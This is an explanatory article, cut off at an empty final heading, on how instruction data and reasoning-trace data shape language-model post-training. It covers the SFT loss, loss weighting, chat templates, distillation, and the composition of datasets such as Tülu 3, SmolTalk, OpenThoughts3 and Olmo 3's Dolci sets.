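# Instruction data and reasoning data in language-model post-training, and what each teaches a model

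## How fine-tuning turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model

Developers use instruction data and reasoning data in post-training, which is all the training a large language model gets after pretraining. Pretraining runs over trillions of tokens of text and leaves a model that can continue almost any document. Developers then fine-tune that model on far smaller sets of prompts with responses. In instruction data, the response answers the request directly. In reasoning data, the prompt is a problem, and the response works through it at length, today often with checks, restarts and dead ends, before giving the final answer. The same post-training procedure, with the same mathematical objective, can produce either an assistant or a reasoning model, depending only on the responses in the training data.

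### What a base model does with a question

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. At each position, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A base model is one that has been pretrained but not fine-tuned.

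This objective doesn't specifically teach a model to follow questions with answers. On an exam sheet, for example, a question is followed by another question. Lambert's (2025) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. The book also prints a real output, in which the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and a calendar note about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

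Both outputs contain the right name, so post-training did not have to supply it. This pair lends some support to the claim that fine-tuning mainly teaches style, but it comes from a single prompt, and Tülu 3 had gone through preference tuning and reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning on written responses. OpenAI had met the same problem years earlier. Its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributes GPT-3's untruthful and toxic outputs partly to the model's training in predicting the next word.

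Some recent base models don't fit the textbook picture, because they already answer questions before fine-tuning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) measured how often several open base models answered a question at all. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the question was placed in a template that set up a conversation between a user and an assistant. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered most often without a template, responding to every question. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without a template, and the paper calls it a "nearly pure base model". The Qwen2.5 models had probably already been trained on a good deal of question-and-answer text, in pretraining or in midtraining (a late stage on a smaller, selected mix). The fine-tuning data is therefore only part of the reason a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model answers questions.

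### The loss

Supervised fine-tuning, or SFT, trains a model to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Call the prompt x and the tokens of the response y₁, y₂ and so on. The quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token after it has read the prompt and all earlier tokens of the response. As Lambert points out, this is the loss of pretraining again, on different text.

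Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France and the response has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and a marker for the end of the response. The model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. With natural logarithms, their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, which sum to 2.30 and average 0.77. The sum is also the negative logarithm of 0.1, the probability of the whole response. The full stop accounts for 60% of the loss because the model gave more probability to continuing the sentence. If training doubles the full stop's probability to 0.5, the sum falls to 1.61. Tokens that the base model already predicts well contribute little to the loss, and most of it comes from places where the response differs from what the model would have written. The model learns to stop because the end marker is included in the loss like any other token.

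During training, the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. In use, it has to continue from its own output, including any mistakes. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch, known as exposure bias, among the built-in limits of plain SFT. It should matter more for a reasoning response than for a one-sentence answer, because a reasoning response has thousands of places to go wrong.

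The sum above runs over response tokens only. The model reads the prompt, but trainers usually multiply the loss on prompt tokens by zero, a step known as prompt masking. For conversations with several turns, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) describes computing the loss on every assistant turn and masking the user turns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for masking, which is that a model should learn to write responses, and including prompts in the loss may lead it to memorise them.

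There is some evidence against training only on the responses. Shi, Yang and Wu (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, trained on the prompts too and tested the results on 21 benchmarks. Scores improved in many cases, especially when long instructions came with short outputs or when the training set was small. In the best case, the score on AlpacaEval 1.0, a test of open-ended answers, more than doubled. They attribute the gain to less overfitting and do not propose to replace the standard method. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives prompt tokens and response tokens separate weights in the loss, which ordinary SFT sets to 0 and 1.

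A less visible choice is whether to divide the loss by the length of the response. Yu and colleagues sum the loss over the response, as above, while Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training*, divide that sum by the number of tokens in the response. For a single example, this only changes the scale of the loss, here from 2.30 to 0.77. In a batch of responses with different lengths, it also changes how much each response contributes. For example, if a batch contains a direct answer of 100 tokens and a reasoning response of 9,900, with the same loss per token, the reasoning response makes up 99% of the summed loss. Averaging within each response first makes the two count equally, so each token of the short answer weighs 99 times as much as a token of the long one. Reasoning data can therefore make up almost all of the loss when it is summed over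 all tokens, even if half the examples are instruction data.

In the *Tülu 3* report, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe finding this by accident. Models trained with their own code scored differently from models they had trained in other settings. They traced most of the gap to a common software library. When the library split a batch to save memory, it averaged the loss separately within each piece, which changed the weight of each example without warning. They switched to a plain sum, which gives every token equal weight, and found that this generally worked better on their early data mixes. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) uses the same setting in its comparison of datasets to keep short examples from having too much influence. Published formulas do not always match the code, and two groups that fine-tune on "the same data" may weight it quite differently.

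Trainers also take smaller steps in SFT than in pretraining, to adapt the model to the new examples without damaging its existing abilities. For OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert gives a peak learning rate (which sets the size of each step) of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT, thirty times lower.

### Templates, traces and teachers

A fine-tuned assistant still continues text, but a chat template makes the continuation an answer. The template is a fixed pattern that wraps each message in special tokens. These tokens mark where the message begins and ends and whether it belongs to the user, the assistant, or the system, which is the role for the developer's background instructions. The software then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. Because every training example had this format, the most likely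 continuation is a response.

A base model may be unable to use these markers. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from the generation after Qwen2.5, produced gibberish when prompts came in chat format. A small exercise that accompanies Lambert's textbook fine-tunes a base OLMo 2 model with one billion parameters on No Robots, a set of about 10,000 examples written by people. At the start, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and emits malformed role markers. After a few hundred steps, it gives concise answers and ends them properly. The choice of template seems to matter much less than having one. When Lambert and colleagues tried five templates on an early version of their data, average benchmark scores ranged from 51.6 to 53.0.

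Reasoning models also divide the response into a rationale r followed by an answer a, which Yu and colleagues write as y = [r; a]. A pair of tags usually encloses the rationale, or reasoning trace, so that software can tell it from the answer. The Qwen3 template reproduced in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024) has these tags with nothing between them, followed by the output, so a direct answer can take the same form as a reasoned one.

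*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on its reasoning model of the same name, includes part of a trace in which the model tries to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges, and arrives at a fourth-degree equation in x. Then it breaks off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts again from the original equation. An SFT dataset made of such traces contains the abandoned attempts as well as the successful ones. Wrong steps, correct steps and the word "wait" all add to the loss in the same way.

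The loss only requires a model to predict the tokens of a trace, so the survey by Yu and colleagues claims more than the loss guarantees when it says that training on long traces compels a model to internalise the causal structure of a problem, beyond surface correlations. That may happen, but experiments are needed to show whether the model learns the method of reasoning or just its style. The final answer makes up a small fraction of the tokens, so some researchers mask the trace and train on the answer alone. The survey describes one such method, SFTKey, which aims to keep long traces from outweighing the answer.

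People now write few of these responses. In distillation, a developer collects responses from a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, to reproduce them. Developers use this method for both instruction and reasoning data. Most of the roughly one million instruction examples used to train Tülu 3 are synthetic, with responses from models such as GPT-4o. For reasoning, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1. According to DeepSeek, these students did better than small models it had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. The student gets only the teacher's text and has no access to the process that made the teacher write that way.

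Two other post-training methods use data without example answers for the model to copy. In preference tuning, each prompt comes with two responses and a judgement of which is better, and training makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), each prompt comes with a way to check the result, such as a known final answer or a set of tests for a program. The model writes attempts and earns a reward when one passes the check. RLVR without any SFT raised the score of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model behind the trace above, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

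### What counts as evidence

The evidence for what instruction or reasoning data teaches a model varies greatly in strength. Inspecting a public dataset can show how long the traces are, who or what wrote them and how many contain errors, but not what a model will learn from them. Developers' reports describe what a company did and how the finished model scored, but they seldom separate the effects of each step. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went through SFT, reinforcement learning, more SFT and more reinforcement learning, and its final scores don't show how much each stage contributed. The reports can be vague even on simple facts. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the size of the first SFT set as "thousands" of examples, while Lambert puts it at more than 100,000. Measurements inside a model, such as Li and colleagues' analysis of how each kind of data affects parameter updates, describe the training process,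 but researchers still have to test the resulting behaviour. To isolate an effect, a researcher has to run an ablation, which means training the same base model more than once and changing a single ingredient. Chance can affect these results too. Lambert and colleagues fine-tuned their 70-billion-parameter model three times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and the average scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. At 8 billion parameters, the scores from five seeds stayed within 0.3 points of each other, so a two-point gap between datasets might reflect a real difference at that size but could be due to chance in the larger model.

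## What instruction datasets and reasoning datasets contain

An instruction dataset and a reasoning dataset can contain the same question. The two invented records below follow the format of real ones and differ only in the response.

| Part of the record | Instruction record | Reasoning record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A shop raises the price of a coat by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%. The coat now costs £96. What did it cost at first? | The same |
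| Trace | None | The price goes up 20% and comes down 20%, so the changes cancel and it cost £96 at first. Wait, the cut applies to the higher price. Let me test £96: up 20% is £115.20, and 80% of that is £92.16. That isn't £96, so they don't cancel. Call the first price p. Then p × 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96p, and 0.96p = 96 gives p = 100. Check: 100 goes up to 120, and 80% of 120 is 96. Good. |
| Answer | The coat cost £100 at first. Together the two changes multiply the price by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, and £96 ÷ 0.96 = £100. | The coat cost £100 at first. |

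The trace opens with a common wrong answer, followed by a test that rules it out, an equation, and a check of the result against the original problem. The instruction record also contains a calculation, so steps alone don't distinguish the two kinds of data, but it leaves out everything the writer tried first. Many maths examples in instruction datasets work through a solution step by step, as a textbook would, with no false starts.

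Some real questions appear in both instruction and reasoning datasets. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two datasets for the Allen Institute for AI's newer open models. Dolci Think trains a reasoning model, and Dolci Instruct trains an assistant that answers directly. Dolci Think includes about 99,000 science examples with their reasoning traces. For Dolci Instruct, the team deleted the traces and the special tokens around them and kept the text that followed. A model trained on these shortened examples learns to give answers immediately, although the teacher model wrote them after long reasoning.

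### From reworded benchmarks to model-written requests

The first instruction datasets reused existing benchmarks. Google's FLAN (2021) took tasks built to test models, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and used templates to reword each example as a plain request. T0, from the same year, did much the same with prompts from many contributors. The responses were the benchmarks' labels, often a word or two long.

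For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI paid contractors to write responses like those a helpful assistant would give, which was slow and expensive. Self-Instruct (2022) started from 175 tasks written by people and had GPT-3 write new instructions and then answer them. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) used a similar method with a stronger OpenAI model to produce 52,000 examples.

Magpie (2024) generates instruction data without any starting tasks. It gives a chat model only the part of the chat template that comes before a user's message. The model then writes something a user might ask, because that is the most likely continuation. Magpie then has the model answer that request.

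Current datasets include data from all of these methods. According to *Fixing It in Post*, a later version of FLAN makes up 9.9% of the examples in the Tülu 3 mix, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, makes up 10.4%. No Robots and OpenAssistant, in which people wrote the responses, together make up less than 2%. About 31% comes from synthetic prompts that name a persona, a kind of person who might ask the question, so that the model doesn't keep writing the same problem.

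### Current instruction mixes

Lambert and colleagues gathered 23.3 million candidate prompts for Tülu 3 from more than 20 sources and kept 939,344 examples, about 4%. They first selected real users' requests and existing datasets for particular skills, then had GPT-4o write prompts to fill the gaps they still saw in maths, coding, safety and following precise instructions.

SmolTalk is about the same size, at 1.04 million examples, but Hugging Face built it to make very small models good at conversation. About 40% of it consists of conversations written with an extended version of the Magpie method. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated more examples for summarising, rewriting and obeying constraints, and the developers added existing maths and code data.

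Source names are a poor guide to what such a mix contains. Maths makes up 4.6% of SmolTalk when counted by source. *Fixing It in Post* used a language model to label each example by its content and found 23%. NuminaMath, a maths collection that the count by source lists under "reasoning", accounts for about 10 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest is probably in the general-purpose conversations.

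Dolci Instruct is more than twice as large, with 2.15 million prompts, and it covers tasks that are rare in the older mixes. By Ettinger and colleagues' counts, logic puzzles and other problems with verifiable answers make up 22% of it, more than chat and precise instructions together. Another 11% teaches the model to use tools. In a tool-use record, the system message lists the available functions, the assistant's turn includes a function call written as code, and a separate "environment" role returns the result.

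Most of this tool use was simulated. In about 200,000 of the roughly 229,000 tool-use examples, language models wrote the user's request, the assistant's messages and the function's output. The simulated examples cover 42,600 different functions, while the examples recorded with working tools cover 11. The recorded examples are harder in that more of them need several calls for one request (42% of those about scientific papers and 76% of those about web search, compared with 24% of the simulated ones).

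The team also replaced responses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with ones from GPT-4.1. Two datasets that list the same prompt source may therefore contain responses from different teacher models.

### Worked solutions, lucky guesses and long traces

People also wrote the early reasoning data. GSM8K (2021), an OpenAI dataset of about 8,500 school-level word problems, has human-written solutions that are each a few lines long. By today's standards, those solutions look more like instruction data because they are short and go straight to the answer.

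In STaR (2022), a model writes its own reasoning data. It attempts each problem step by step, a program keeps the attempts that reach the known answer, and the model trains on those before trying again. When the model gets a problem wrong, it is given the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The program checks only final answers, so it also keeps attempts that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

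Long reasoning traces became available as training data when developers let users see them. *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) names Gemini, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 as the models that made this possible. One response was to carefully choose a small set of questions. The s1K dataset, for example, has about 1,000 difficult questions, and its first version used traces from Google's Gemini.

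Guha and colleagues expanded their OpenThoughts series from 114,000 examples to 1 million and then 1.2 million. The first set contained DeepSeek-R1 traces for 89,000 maths examples, 20,000 in code, 4,000 in science and 1,000 puzzles. Software compared maths answers with known ones and ran tests on code, and the team dropped the traces that failed. The second set mixed 600,000 verified maths examples with other, unverified examples. The team did not filter answers in the third set, OpenThoughts3, because no filter they tried clearly beat keeping everything.

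The work in OpenThoughts3 went into the questions instead. From 62 candidate sources, the team settled on five:

- For maths, it used a collection of questions written by a language model.
- For code, it used a collection of competition problems and Code Golf, a forum where people try to solve tasks in as few characters as possible.
- For science, it used physics questions from Stack Exchange and organic chemistry questions that a model had extracted from textbooks.

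GPT-4o-mini rated the difficulty of the code questions, and the team kept the hardest ones. For maths and science, another model answered each question directly, and the team kept the questions with the longest answers. Length is presumably a rough measure of difficulty, although an easy but tedious question can also need a long answer.

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, then wrote 16 responses to each question. The 850,000 maths examples in OpenThoughts3 therefore cover only about 53,000 different problems, and the 100,000 science examples cover about 6,000. Readers who see only the total of 1.2 million examples could greatly overestimate how varied the problems are.

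Dolci Think, which has 2.27 million examples in the version for the smaller Olmo 3 model, includes most of the OpenThoughts3 maths data, with its 16 responses per problem. Some of those responses hit the original limit of about 16,000 tokens before reaching an answer, so Ettinger and colleagues had QwQ-32B regenerate them with twice that limit and discarded any that still didn't finish. They also added about 467,000 Python examples, keeping only those whose programs passed tests written by GPT-4.1.

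A reasoning dataset can include prompts without a right answer, such as requests for advice, if the teacher model writes out its reasoning before it replies. Both Dolci sets contain chat requests from WildChat, safety prompts and multilingual questions, and in Dolci Think these come with reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1.

The filters on Dolci Think suggest what else a student model can pick up from its teacher. Ettinger and colleagues removed responses that mentioned other developers or their models' cutoff dates, responses that repeated themselves excessively, and traces with too many Chinese characters or with Chinese political values. To keep out benchmark questions, they split each one into overlapping sequences of eight tokens and dropped any training example that contained at least half of a question's sequences. In maths, they ignored matches made up mostly of single symbols, because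 different problems can share the same algebra.

The table combines figures from *Fixing It in Post*, Ettinger and colleagues, and Guha and colleagues. Some of the shares are calculated from their counts.

| | Instruction data | Reasoning data |
|---|---|---|
| Subject mix | Tülu 3: 36% maths, 25% information seeking, 15% coding. SmolTalk: 23% maths, 13% coding, about 30% editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice. Dolci Instruct: 22% puzzles and verifiable problems, 21% chat and precise instructions, 15% coding, 13% maths | OpenThoughts3: 71% maths, 21% code, 8% science. Dolci Think: 42% maths and science, 30% code, 20% chat and precise instructions |
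| Response length | Tülu 3 and SmolTalk: roughly 16 to 8,192 tokens for a whole example, prompt included | Limit of about 16,000 tokens per response in OpenThoughts3, and about 32,000 for the responses rewritten for Dolci Think |
| Can a program check the answer? | For maths, code, puzzles and explicit constraints; not for advice, creative writing or most chat | For most examples, but developers don't always do it: OpenThoughts3 has no answer filter, while at least 41% of Dolci Think passed a check |
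| Author of the responses | Mostly models, among them GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct; people wrote a small part | Models: QwQ-32B for OpenThoughts3, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 for Dolci Think |
| What filters usually remove | Duplicates, overlap with benchmarks, poor or irrelevant requests | Easy questions, unfinished traces, repetition, overlap with benchmarks and, in some datasets, wrong answers |

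### An audit of Tülu 3 and SmolTalk

*Fixing It in Post*, a paper by researchers from IBM and the Technical University of Munich, used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to label every example in the Tülu 3 mix and SmolTalk, which together hold about two million examples, too many for people to read. Following labelling prompts that come with Magpie, the model put each example in one of 12 task categories, rated how clear the request was from "very poor" to "excellent", and estimated its difficulty. The labelling failed for less than 3% of the data.

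For a single request and response, the researchers scored the response with a reward model, which gives higher scores to responses people are likely to prefer, and subtracted the score of a reference response to the same request. This method was impractical for whole conversations, so they had Llama rate those from 0 to 5.

Clear requests tended to have better responses, but only among the single exchanges. Conversations mostly scored 5 even when the opening request was poor. The researchers attribute this to users clarifying their requests in later turns, and they give examples. But a judge that gives 5s too easily would produce the same pattern, and we can't tell from the two scales which explanation is right.

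The grades also need to be treated with some caution because they depend on the judge. When the researchers had Qwen2-72B-Instruct grade 30,000 examples from each dataset, it rated far more requests "excellent" than Llama did. They preferred Llama because its grades were more spread out, which doesn't by itself make them more accurate.

Four of the researchers then reviewed 25 examples each and agreed exactly with Llama on 91% of the requests and 93% of the responses. But those 100 examples came from the mix they had already filtered for high grades, so this is weak evidence that Llama can recognise bad data. Some labels were odd. A separate safety classifier flagged a request for help programming a casino game, and sums with no words in them ended up in a Latin American language group.

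Errors like these are too small to explain the broad differences between the datasets. In Tülu 3, 95.5% of examples are a single request and response, while 70% of SmolTalk consists of longer conversations. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice make up about 10% of Tülu 3 and 30% of SmolTalk. Nearly all the text in both datasets was in English. In both, more than 80% of the requests got a grade of "good" or "excellent", and about one in ten got a poor grade. Difficulty had almost no relation to the quality of the response.

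The researchers used the grades to build a new mix, starting with samples of about 100,000 examples from each dataset. They kept conversations with top marks for both request and response, and single exchanges with an "excellent" request and an above-median response. This left about 80,000 examples. Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on these averaged 48.3 on 14 benchmarks, slightly better than with the unfiltered Tülu 3 sample (48.1) and slightly worse than with the unfiltered SmolTalk sample (48.9).

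One likely reason is that the filter had changed the subject mix. Information seeking made up only 12% of the filtered examples, compared with 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. The researchers put back about 3,000 slightly lower-graded examples from the categories that had shrunk. The average rose to 48.6, and the score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 48.8 to 51.2. They had also hoped to restore instruction following. On IFEval, which tests whether responses obey explicit constraints, the smaller SmolLM2 gained 3.3 points, but Llama lost half a point.

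Applying the recipe to the full datasets produced TuluTalk, a mix of 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. Llama averaged 51.6 with TuluTalk, 51.4 with SmolTalk and 50.3 with Tülu 3. The lead over SmolTalk, 0.24 points before rounding, is smaller than the 0.3-point spread between random seeds that Lambert and colleagues found at this size. But TuluTalk came first with all five base models in the study, which is harder to attribute to chance.

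The published results also mistakenly list identical scores for two benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, in every column. For Llama, the averages are correct only if the GPQA scores were about 28 or 29, so the mistake is probably in the GPQA row, not in the averages.

The claim that TuluTalk matches the larger datasets with fewer examples is well supported. It is less clear that the quality grades explain this result. TuluTalk combines two datasets with different strengths, and the main comparison doesn't include a random mix of the two at the same size as TuluTalk. Such a mix might have done just as well.

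### Shares of examples and shares of tokens

The percentages so far count examples, but the loss is computed on tokens. Suppose 90% of a dataset's examples are direct replies of 200 tokens and 10% are traces of 10,000 tokens. In every 100 examples, the replies supply 90 × 200 = 18,000 tokens and the traces supply 10 × 10,000 = 100,000, or about 85% of the training tokens. For the two kinds to supply equal numbers of tokens, traces would have to make up only about 2% of the examples.

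Whether those 85% of tokens dominate training again depends on how the code normalises the loss. If it weights every token equally, the traces get 85% of the total weight, and the model trains mostly on reasoning. If it averages the loss within each response first, the traces get only 10%, and the model trains mostly on chat.

Even with equal weights, the traces may account for less than 85% of the actual loss, because a long trace tends to repeat numbers and phrases from earlier steps, and these repeats are easy to predict.

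If the software cuts off every response at 4,000 tokens, the traces' share of the tokens drops to 69%, and each trace loses its ending, including the final answer.

### What inspection cannot show

The trace in the coat example includes a check. A model trained on thousands of such traces might learn to check its results, or it might learn only to write "Check:" before repeating them, and a reader can't tell which from the trace.

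Judging the data by eye can also lead to wrong predictions. Guha and colleagues trained models to compare datasets and found that removing wrong answers did not help. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 was no better a teacher than QwQ-32B, although it scores 23 points higher on JEEBench, a science and maths test.

The files for one stage of training also don't contain everything the model has learned from. The base model behind Olmo 3 had already seen instruction data and reasoning traces in midtraining. Ettinger and colleagues then fine-tuned their assistant on Dolci Instruct, starting from the model they had trained on Dolci Think. The assistant was meant to answer without a reasoning trace, but it had already trained on more than two million examples with one, and nothing in Dolci Instruct shows this.

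## How post-training sets compare with pretraining corpora in size and role

Few developers publish enough to compare a model's fine-tuning set with its earlier training data. Olmo 3 is the best example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the base models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and midtrained them on 100 billion. They then prepared the models for longer documents, using 50 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for the 32-billion-parameter model. After that, they fine-tuned on Dolci Think and Dolci Instruct.

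### Tokens, examples and days

Developers count pretraining data in tokens and usually count SFT data in examples, so comparing their sizes requires an average number of tokens per example. The pool of midtraining data for Olmo 3 includes older instruction and reasoning datasets, with document and token counts for each. In that pool, Tülu 3 examples average about 830 tokens, OpenThoughts2 traces about 5,000, and a set of maths traces by QwQ-32B, the model that also wrote most of Dolci Think, about 10,900. The estimates in the table assume that Dolci Instruct examples are about as long as those in Tülu 3, and that the average length in Dolci Think is somewhere between those of the two sets of traces.

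| Olmo 3 stage | Size | Pretraining tokens for each token here |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens | 1 |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | 59 |
| Long-context extension | 50 billion tokens (7B model) or 100 billion (32B model) | 118 or 59 |
| Dolci Think | 2.27 million examples, roughly 11 to 25 billion tokens (estimate) | Roughly 240 to 520 |
| Dolci Instruct | 2.15 million examples, roughly 1.8 billion tokens (estimate) | Roughly 3,300 |

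The team trained the reasoning model for two passes over its SFT data, so counting the tokens the model read instead of the tokens in the file halves the ratio of pretraining tokens to Dolci Think tokens. Pretraining was still more than a hundred times larger. Dolci Think has only 5% more examples than Dolci Instruct, but by these estimates it has 6 to 14 times as many tokens.

Post-training takes a larger share of a project's time than of its training text. The 32-billion-parameter Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, around 47 for the base model and around nine for post-training. Post-training therefore took 16% of the time but used perhaps 1% of the text. The nine days also cover preference tuning and reinforcement learning, and the team ran the post-training stages several times with different settings.

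Other developers work on a similar scale. SK Telecom pretrained A.X K1, a Korean and English model with 519 billion parameters, on about 10 trillion tokens. According to the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), it then fine-tuned the model on 4.60 million examples with reasoning traces and 2.91 million without. DeepSeek-R1's main SFT set was much smaller, at about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek describes roughly 600,000 as reasoning data and the other 200,000 as covering tasks such as writing, factual questions and translation.

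Post-training sets differ in subject as well as size. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes Ring-1T, a reasoning model with a trillion parameters, whose SFT data was 46% mathematics, 26% science and engineering, 20% code and 8% everything else. A.X K1's thinking set is 46% science and general knowledge, 22% mathematics and 19% code. General requests make up 2% of that set and 31% of the non-thinking one. Comparing models trained on these two sets therefore means comparing different mixes of subjects as well as responses with and without reasoning traces.

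### Who speaks, and in what form

The size ratios are a poor guide to how much each kind of text influences the model, because the two kinds serve different purposes. Pretraining text is broad, and most of it isn't addressed to anyone in particular. Web pages are the largest source of Olmo 3's pretraining text, which also includes academic papers and code. Ettinger and colleagues selected the web pages by topic and quality, raising the share of science and software, discarding the lowest-rated 40% of the text on each topic and repeating the best pages up to seven times. These steps changed the mix of pages but didn't turn them into replies.

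A page about percentages may teach a model that a 20% rise followed by a 20% cut multiplies a price by 0.96. The coat example in the previous section relies on the same fact but adds a user's request, an assistant's reply, a format for the reply and a point where it ends. Forum threads and published interviews have some of these features too, but they don't show the model that its role is always to answer.

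Post-training supplies some information that ordinary web text can't, such as the new model's name. Dolci Think has 290 examples about Olmo's identity, or roughly one in every 7,800.

Fine-tuning on a relatively small set can also lower scores sharply by changing the form of the responses. After SFT on Dolci Think, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 69.6% on the 2024 AIME. After further training on Dolci Instruct, which by the estimates above has less than a sixth as many tokens, the assistant built on this model scored 6.7%. On MATH, a set of easier competition problems, the score fell from 94.4% to 65.1%.

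The assistant had also stopped writing the long working that helps a model with such problems, so its lower scores don't necessarily mean it had lost ability. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning later raised its scores to 44.3% on AIME and 87.3% on MATH. These scores don't show whether those stages recovered something the model still had or taught it again.

### Where the assistant starts from

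Ettinger and colleagues call the use of the Think model a "warm start" for the assistant and report that it improved performance significantly. They compared two intermediate versions of the smaller Instruct model. The version that first went through SFT on reasoning data averaged 47.8 on ten benchmarks, compared with 44.5 for the version that did not. The MATH score rose from 60.3 to 65.9, and the score on the HumanEval coding test rose from 63.8 to 68.7. Scores on AlpacaEval and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, barely changed.

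So learning from traces left some benefit even in a model that no longer wrote them. On MATH, that benefit was under six points, while the Think model scored nearly 30 points higher than the assistant did after SFT, so most of the advantage seems to depend on writing out the trace.

The comparison also doesn't show what caused the benefit, because the warm-started model had trained on more examples, many of them about maths and code. A fair test of the traces would need another model trained on the same number of extra tokens, but with direct answers to the same questions.

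SK Telecom instead made two copies of the pretrained A.X K1, fine-tuned one on each SFT set, and averaged their parameters, with 80% of the weight on the thinking copy. The merged model performed reasonably but sometimes mixed up the modes, for example by not closing the tag around a trace. SK Telecom then trained it further on prompts each paired with both a reasoned response and a direct one, and finally used reinforcement learning. A tag in the prompt determines whether the finished model writes a trace. It scores 87.2 on HumanEval+, a stricter version of HumanEval, with a trace and 79.9 without one.

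These two reports can't show whether it's better to train on reasoning data first or to train two copies and merge them. The models differ in size, languages, base corpus and teacher models, and each company followed only one of the two plans to the end. Such reports are good evidence that a recipe can work, but the ablations that developers run during development are better evidence for the effect of a single component.

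### Instruction data and traces in midtraining

Ettinger and colleagues ran several such tests on the midtraining mix, which also shows how far the stages now overlap. About 8.3 billion of its 100 billion tokens are reasoning traces, many of them from datasets that others had published for post-training. Another 6.1 billion are instruction data, mostly from FLAN but including most of Tülu 3's SFT examples. That is more than three times the estimated size of Dolci Instruct, so the assistant was trained on more instruction tokens before post-training than during its own SFT stage.

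The mix also contains almost 14 billion tokens of synthetic questions and answers, some of which GPT-4o-mini made by turning Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. These could reasonably be classified as instruction data or not.

To find out what the instruction data and traces contributed, the team midtrained a model on a version of the mix without them and filled the space with other data, so that both runs had 100 billion tokens. The base model's average score was 48.8 without them and 50.7 with them. Every group of tests improved:

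| Test group | Without instruction data and traces | With both |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science and maths subjects | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 74.0 | 75.7 |
| Short written answers | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| Maths | 43.1 | 48.7 |
| Code | 23.3 | 24.4 |
| Filling gaps in code | 29.2 | 31.9 |

The team concludes that these kinds of data help even before post-training. That seems likely for maths, where the gain is largest. The smaller gains need more caution, because this test used an early version of the mix, before the team removed leaked benchmark questions. FLAN, which was in only one of the two runs, turned out to be one of the sources with the most leaks. Leaks had inflated some scores on the reading tests DROP and SQuAD, though GSM8K scores improved once the leaked questions were gone.

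The test added both kinds of data at once, so its results can't separate their effects. In a smaller experiment, the team tested traces alone. They created two reasoning datasets for midtraining. In one, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini produced traces for tasks that require a particular habit, such as recovering from a mistake in a maths solution or working backwards from an answer. The other had puzzles whose answers a Python program could check. In a short run of 5 billion tokens, a model trained partly on these traces scored 26.8 on GSM8K and 19.5 on HumanEval, compared with 18.4 and 7.9 for a model trained only on web text. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 55.2 to 53.7.

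The same trade-off appeared on a larger scale. The team tried one 100-billion-token mix that favoured maths, code and traces and left out instruction data and question answering, and another that did the reverse. The maths score was 60.8 with the first mix and 27.5 with the second. On multiple-choice questions outside science and maths, the second mix did better, with 78.1 against 69.6. The final mix came close to the better score in both areas (57.3 and 77.4). The two extreme mixes differ in too many ways to credit the traces with the maths gain, but the result explains why the team didn't fill midtraining with reasoning data.

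### A score of zero

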